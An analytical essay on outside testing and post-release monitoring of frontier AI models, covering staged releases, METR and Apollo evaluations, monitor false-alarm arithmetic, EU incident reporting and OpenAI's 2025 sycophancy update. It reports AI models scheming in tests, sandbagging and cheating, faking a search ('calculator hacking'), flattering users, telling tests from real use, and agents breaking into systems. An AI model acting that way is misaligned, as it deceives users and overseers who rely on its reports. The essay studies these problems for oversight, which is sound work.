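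The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers fear that the affair has discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

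The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled, possibly for legal reasons, and the researchers know only what the company told them. Either way, employees now have reason to hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions. A written list of what staff may share, with a named person who can approve other requests within a day, would protect both the company's secrets and its employees. Without one, evaluators may never learn that the version they are testing has a different filter from the one about to launch.

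### Making outside tests compulsory

Outside testing depends on agreements that companies can decline or end. Under what Anthropic calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but the pledge doesn't specify how many days evaluators get or which stages they can test. Under California's law, large developers must describe the role of outside evaluators but don't have to use any.

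In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments, undergo outside testing and have evaluators inside their companies. It would also let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means companies shaping regulation to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals.

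Sacks's suspicion is understandable. A month of outside testing before each release is a small expense for Anthropic, which already has its evaluators in place, and might be a serious one for a new competitor. But the plan is aimed at frontier developers, who are all well funded, and lawmakers could exempt smaller ones, as California did with some of its duties. The charge also has little bearing on whether outside testing works, and a rule that benefits the company that proposed it can still be a good one.

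Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, points out another difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Auditors need a standard to audit against, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. A law requiring audits now might therefore produce certificates based on the evaluator's opinion. This is a strong argument for publishing evidence along with verdicts, but a weaker one against compulsory tests of filters or hacking skills, where methods are more mature and an outsider can at least show that an attack works.

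### Three designs for a staged release

A developer could commission a full outside test at every stage, commission a short test of whatever changed, or give standing access to a team that follows the product throughout. The choice depends partly on how many testers there are.

Suppose ten developers each release six stages a year, and a full test for one risk takes one team four weeks. Fully testing every stage for that risk would take 240 team-weeks, or five teams working 48 weeks a year. Covering the code's four main risks would take 20 teams. If each developer instead had one full test and five one-week tests a year, the total would fall to 90 team-weeks per risk, and eight teams could cover all four. Standing access would take at least ten teams, one for each developer, and those teams would still have to call in biologists or specialists in speech.

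| | Full test each time | Short test of the change | Standing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing time for six stages | 24 weeks | 9 weeks | Little extra, once the team is in place |
| Main strength | Doesn't rely on old results | Quick, and aimed at what is new | Sees decisions as well as models |
| Main weakness | Too few testers, and pressure to hurry | The developer decides what counts as changed | The team may grow too close to the company |
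| Independence | Strongest if testers choose the methods | Depends on who sets the scope | Weakest without clear rights to publish |

Running a full test at every stage could be less safe than it sounds. With too few good testers, companies would hire inexperienced ones or rush the experienced ones, which METR complained about in 2025. Much of the work would also repeat results nobody doubts.

Short tests make far better use of testers, provided the developer describes the change correctly. If OpenAI had asked an outsider to test only GPT-Live's speech, nobody might have been responsible for testing the handover to GPT-5.5. The evaluator should therefore see the full list of differences between the two configurations and reserve perhaps one day of a five-day test to investigate anything it finds suspicious.

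Standing access can correct that weakness, because a resident team can see decisions that outsiders rarely hear about, including a decision that a feature needs no new test. It also saves the weeks that a new evaluator spends on contracts and learning the system. But evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff for a year find it harder to write a damning report, so the resident team's members should rotate. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which should also help. Irene Solaiman, the Hugging Face policy chief who led OpenAI's report on GPT-2, cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

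The designs work best together. For the hypothetical model Heron, outsiders would run full hacking and biology tests in March, with the prototype code tool connected and the safeguards off. In June, experts in speech and fraud would spend a week or two testing the voice filters. In September, outsiders would run another full hacking test on the retrained model and its code tool. A small resident team would not run any of these tests, but it could read the developer's reasons for treating the June change as minor and publish any disagreement before the voice feature reached users.

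## What assessment after release can and cannot establish

OpenAI released GPT-4o's text output to the public in May 2024, and only then worked with METR and Apollo Research on an external assessment of what the model could do on its own. An assessment after release can correct an earlier judgement or inform the next stage, but it comes too late to justify releasing the stage that users already have.

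### METR and Apollo on GPT-4o

METR connected GPT-4o to a simple agent program and gave it 86 tasks from 31 families to do on virtual computers. The tasks covered software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general research and computer use. METR meant them to test skills needed for more worrying abilities, such as copying itself to other machines or speeding up AI research. It compared the model's scores with those of people working under different time limits. According to OpenAI, METR found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. METR itself ranked GPT-4o above GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, and slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

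The result is good evidence against a large gain in ability, but 86 tasks are too few to detect a moderate one. If the tasks were independent and each model solved about half of them, the 95% interval for the difference between two models would extend about 15 points either way. Tasks in the same family tend to succeed or fail together, and if each family counted as only one task, the interval would extend about 25 points either way. Comparing the models task by task would narrow the interval somewhat.

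Apollo tested for scheming, which it defines as an AI gaming its overseers to achieve a goal. Its 14 tasks measured whether GPT-4o could reason about itself and about what others believe.

| Ability | What the test involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing about itself | Questions about its own situation | Moderate |
| Understanding others' beliefs | Questions about simple stories | Strong |
| Reasoning about itself during a task | Noticing that it must modify itself to succeed | Weak |
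| Using others' beliefs during a task | Creating or exploiting a false belief | Weak |
| Combining the two | Obeying its developers only when watched | Weak |

"Strong" meant passing at least half the tasks at the hardest level, and "weak" meant passing only at the easiest. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, but Apollo had used basic agents and made only a modest effort to elicit the model's capabilities. GPT-4o did well when Apollo asked it about beliefs but poorly when it had to use them, and a better agent program might close that kind of gap.

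### What the two assessments could support

For the text stage, the assessments gave some independent evidence, consistent with OpenAI's own tests, that OpenAI hadn't released a dangerously autonomous model. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the work to 7 August, the day before the system card came out, when people had already been using GPT-4o for more than two months. If METR had found evidence of dangerous autonomy, OpenAI could have restricted the model, but only after users had been exposed to the risk.

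The results were more useful for the voice stage, because the new voice mode was still in a limited alpha. METR's agent already had tools that voice users lacked, so its low scores were a fair reason not to repeat the autonomy tests for voice. Neither group tested speech, so the results weren't evidence about spoken persuasion, voice imitation or the audio filters.

The August results also soon became harder to rely on. By April 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, each with further training. Anyone using the results then would have needed to show that none of the updates had changed the abilities METR and Apollo measured.

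METR's tests of OpenAI's next model, o1-preview, in September 2024 show another limit. METR found that the model didn't exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities because small changes to the agent program had raised its scores a lot and many of its failures looked fixable. This problem can affect late tests as easily as early ones.

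METR assessed GPT-5 before its release in 2025 and looked for reasons to distrust the scores. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the model's reasoning, which made deliberate underperformance look unlikely and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. A score alone can't provide this reassurance, whether testing happens before or after release.

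### Ways of studying a model in use

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the evidence available after release into data on how companies build a model into products, how people use those products, and what harm follows. A developer can see a great deal of what happens in its own app but much less of what API customers build, and it usually learns of harm only when somebody reports it.

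| Method | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | Hidden abilities and breakable safeguards | How often users run into them |
| Usage analysis | Common uses that nobody expected | Rare conversations |
| Misuse monitoring | Known kinds of abuse | New kinds, and abuse that looks innocent |
| Bug bounties | Flaws that skilled people can exploit | Flaws worth more to a criminal than the reward |
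| Incident reports | Harm outside the chat window | Harm that nobody connects to the model |

Anthropic's Clio is an example of usage analysis. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) explains that Clio sorts a batch of chat transcripts into groups of similar conversations and has Claude label each group. The purpose is to find "unknown unknowns", uses that nobody thought to look for. Clio could show a developer that thousands of people have started using a new voice mode as a therapist, but one person planning an attack wouldn't form a group for it to find.

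Incident databases are useful for discovering kinds of harm but poor at measuring how common they are. The OECD's monitor, for instance, collects news stories, so its numbers depend on what journalists cover. Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises drug companies against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. If twelve people report that a voice assistant encouraged them to hurt themselves, the true number could be twelve or twelve thousand. Knowing the total number of conversations doesn't help without knowing what share of cases people report.

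### What the EU code requires after release

Measure 3.5 of the EU code requires signatories to monitor a model once it is on the market. They use the findings to judge whether its risks might have become unacceptable and whether to update the Model Report. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the text lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, support for academic studies, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs that the model was used. Signatories must consider the list but don't have to use every method. Those that run their own products must also monitor the model there.

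Signatories must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the same version with the fewest safeguards, and the written reasoning of both, unless the model counts as similarly safe. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms are much better than those in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which required the company's approval to publish. But 30 business days is six weeks, so a company that moves to its next stage after a month could do so before the public can read about a flaw in the previous stage.

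The code sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a copy of the weights leaving the company | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
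| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to an incident is enough to require a report. The signatory sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keeps the records for at least five years.

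Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors poorly also gets later deadlines. Anthropic found one of its models' break-ins in August 2026, seven months after it happened, so if the five-day rule applied, the five days would have begun in August. To limit this problem, the code directs signatories to search police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easy for customers and users to report incidents.

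It is unclear how well these duties will work. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents reportable under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes gaps between frameworks in how they define, monitor and report incidents. According to *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), researchers have rarely checked whether reporting duties take effect when a deployed system causes harm.

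### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer tries 300 forbidden requests on a new image filter, and the filter stops them all. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would stop all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The result therefore only just rules out a 1% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level. The 3/n limit gives the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

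*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough a study's methods for detecting harm were when it reports none, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The same questions apply to assessments of AI models.

If a monitor catches a share s of failures and finds none in n conversations, the developer can rule out failure rates above about 3/(s × n). With 300,000 conversations, that limit is one in 100,000 for a perfect monitor, one in 50,000 for a monitor that catches half of failures, and one in 10,000 for one that catches a tenth. A developer that doesn't know what share its monitor catches can't calculate the limit.

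The length of an assessment matters most for harms that build up over time. Three hundred thousand conversations from a feature's first week provide no evidence of how it affects people who use it every evening for a year.

A model can also answer the same question differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that testers who take only one or a few answers to each prompt may get a false sense of security. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 2,000 attempts, a single test will almost certainly miss it, but some user will get it if enough people send the prompt.

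### Ten cases in ten million conversations

Monitoring live use provides far more data than any test, but the most important cases can be extremely rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 10 involve serious misuse, and its monitor catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. The monitor would correctly flag about 9 conversations and wrongly flag about 10,000.

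| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Everything else | About 10,000 | About 9,990,000 | 9,999,990 |

The monitor flags about 10,009 conversations, but only nine are real cases, or roughly one in 1,100. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take one person more than 800 hours. For half the flags to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1.1 million harmless conversations.

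The same thing happens in published tests. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to detect hidden intentions in models' answers. In one category, where half the examples were real cases, the model found 99% of them and 82% of its flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 22% of the harmless examples. If only 5% of the examples were real cases and its error rates stayed the same, about 19% of its flags would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumed that 8% of cases were bad and set two requirements for a monitor: it had to catch at least 75% of the bad cases, and at least 70% of its alarms had to be correct. None of the models tested met both.

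Developers can reduce false alarms by checking in steps. If a slower, more careful monitor reviewed the 10,009 flagged conversations, caught 90% of the real cases and wrongly kept 1% of the others, about 108 conversations would remain, including eight real cases. Two people could read those in a day. However, the whole system would then miss about two real cases in ten instead of one.

Grouping flags by account can help even more. Suppose the 10 million conversations came from a million people having ten each, and one person was responsible for all ten cases of misuse. That person would collect about nine flags. If false alarms were independent, the chance that even one ordinary user would collect three or more is about 12%. But false alarms cluster, because a virologist will trigger a biology monitor most working days. Someone careful can also spread requests over several accounts. Even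 so, a small team can investigate a list of a few hundred heavily flagged accounts.

### Checking a forecast against real use

Developers can also use post-release data to check how accurate their pre-release predictions were. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for forecasts of the kind it made for GPT-5.6. Before release, the new model answers samples of past ChatGPT conversations, and graders count how often its replies break the rules. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on the model's real conversations and compares the rates.

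The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method had predicted the right direction 84% of the time. For forbidden content it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. But overall, its forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed.

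The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and measured 35.2 after release, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce. Without the measurement after release, OpenAI wouldn't have known that the forecast was wrong or what to fix before the next one.

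The method is unlikely to find very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing among a million. The method also can't predict much about a new tool, such as a browser, because the replayed requests come from users who knew they didn't have it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones of Anthropic, Tong and colleagues, partly addresses the problem of rare failures. The researchers estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces a harmful answer, even if none appears. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

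A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is far more informative than "no failures seen". The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of prompts after release as the testers did before, so it is better suited to a wider release of an existing feature than to a new one. It also doesn't account for attackers who learn from each attempt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that searches for severe behaviour and then estimates how often ordinary prompts would cause it.

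### The sycophancy update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a retrained version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI released the update. The update generally did well on the company's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time. In an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some staff who spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released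 it because the test results were favourable.

The sycophancy appears to have resulted from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately couldn't have revealed this combined effect.

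The A/B test is the most worrying part of this case because it was a small staged release and its result was wrong. It measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. Testing with ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in that result. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

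After the rollout finished on Friday 25 April, OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday the fault was clear. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Responding this quickly depended on OpenAI hosting the model and still having a working older version.

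OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes add a trial for volunteers. It promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations, and wrote that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch." This update would probably not have set off the capability triggers in companies' safety frameworks, since it made the model more flattering without making it notably more capable.

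Monitoring worked here because the fault showed up in ordinary conversations, where many people could notice it. If the model had encouraged only one user in 100,000 to stop taking medication, a weekend of monitoring would probably have missed it. The rollback also couldn't undo anything people had already done on the model's advice. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) was still trying to identify the resulting harms, prompted by a news article about people a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling".

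### What stays hidden

Usage records show only what people have tried. A model may be on sale for a year with a dangerous ability that no user has looked for, or that appears only with a better agent program or more computing power, as in AISI's hacking tests. When a better elicitation method appears, the developer has to rerun capability tests on models already in use.

Misuse can also continue where the company that released the model can't see it. Somebody might ask one company's model about chemistry and another's about equipment, then do the rest offline. Each company would see only a few ordinary questions, and neither would learn what happened. A company's assessment may also leave out much of the use of its own models. OpenAI's main forecasts excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, which together cover much of the use that an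 image or document feature would add. Watermarks and similar marks can help trace a fake recording to the model that made it, but only after someone has found the recording and become suspicious.

Slow harms are also difficult to assess because their cause is hard to establish. Suppose a survey finds that people who talk to a voice assistant every day are lonelier than those who don't. The assistant may have made them lonely, or lonely people may talk to it more. To tell which, researchers need to follow similar people with and without the assistant for months, which is impossible once everyone has it.

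A staged release offers a rare chance to test whether a voice feature increases emotional reliance. If 10,000 people want early access, the company can give the feature to a randomly chosen half in June and the rest in December, and compare the two groups before December. Companies already assign users at random in A/B tests that last days or weeks. Keeping the groups apart for six months would cost some revenue, and some people in the waiting group would use a competitor's product. The comparison would still give much better evidence about emotional reliance than reading transcripts for worrying remarks.

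Even perfect detection comes too late to prevent some harms. Once an attacker has released a pathogen, detecting it can help limit the damage but can't undo the release.

### Learning by releasing

The best argument for releasing a model to learn about it is that tests differ from real use, and models can often distinguish the two. In the study by Williams and colleagues, a copy of GPT-5.2 correctly classified at least 98.9% of the test transcripts in each category, and misclassified about 5% of real conversations as tests. Users also do things that testers don't anticipate. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said that real use helps it spot subtle problems, and it had noticed people relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A company that waited for complete knowledge would never release a model, and would learn little in the meantime.

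One objection to learning from release is that users bear the risk of the experiment, usually without having agreed to it. People affected by a fake photograph, as in the Grok case, or by a hacked hospital may never have used the product. Learning this way also requires failures that are common enough to notice, quick enough to trace and mild enough to repair. The sycophancy update met the first two conditions and, for most people, the third, but help with a biological weapon meets none of them.

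Detection is also of little use if nobody can act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a warning has to reach a person or mechanism that can intervene. It adds that fixed limits on what a system may do can prevent harm without anyone having to recognise each dangerous action. For example, a voice assistant that can't transfer money doesn't need a monitor for fraudulent transfers.

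Which side is right depends on the harm. Releasing a feature to a few thousand people is a reasonable way to learn whether it refuses too much, misunderstands accents or flatters its users. It isn't a reasonable way to learn whether a model can help make a pathogen, because the developer can test that beforehand with the safeguards off, and the first clear evidence from users might be a catastrophe. Replaying old conversations with a new model gives developers some of the benefit of a release without exposing anyone to that model, but it requires records of people using earlier models.

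A developer that does release a feature in order to learn from it should decide beforehand what it expects to see, what would stop the next stage, who can switch the feature off, and how long to wait. It can calculate the waiting time. Suppose a company wants to rule out a serious failure in more than one voice conversation in 100,000, and knows that its monitor catches half of such failures. By the formula above, it needs 600,000 conversations without a confirmed failure. If 10,000 trial users each have three conversations a day, that takes 20 days. If the company opens the feature to everyone after a week, it has only 210,000 conversations and can't yet rule out a rate of nearly three in 100,000.
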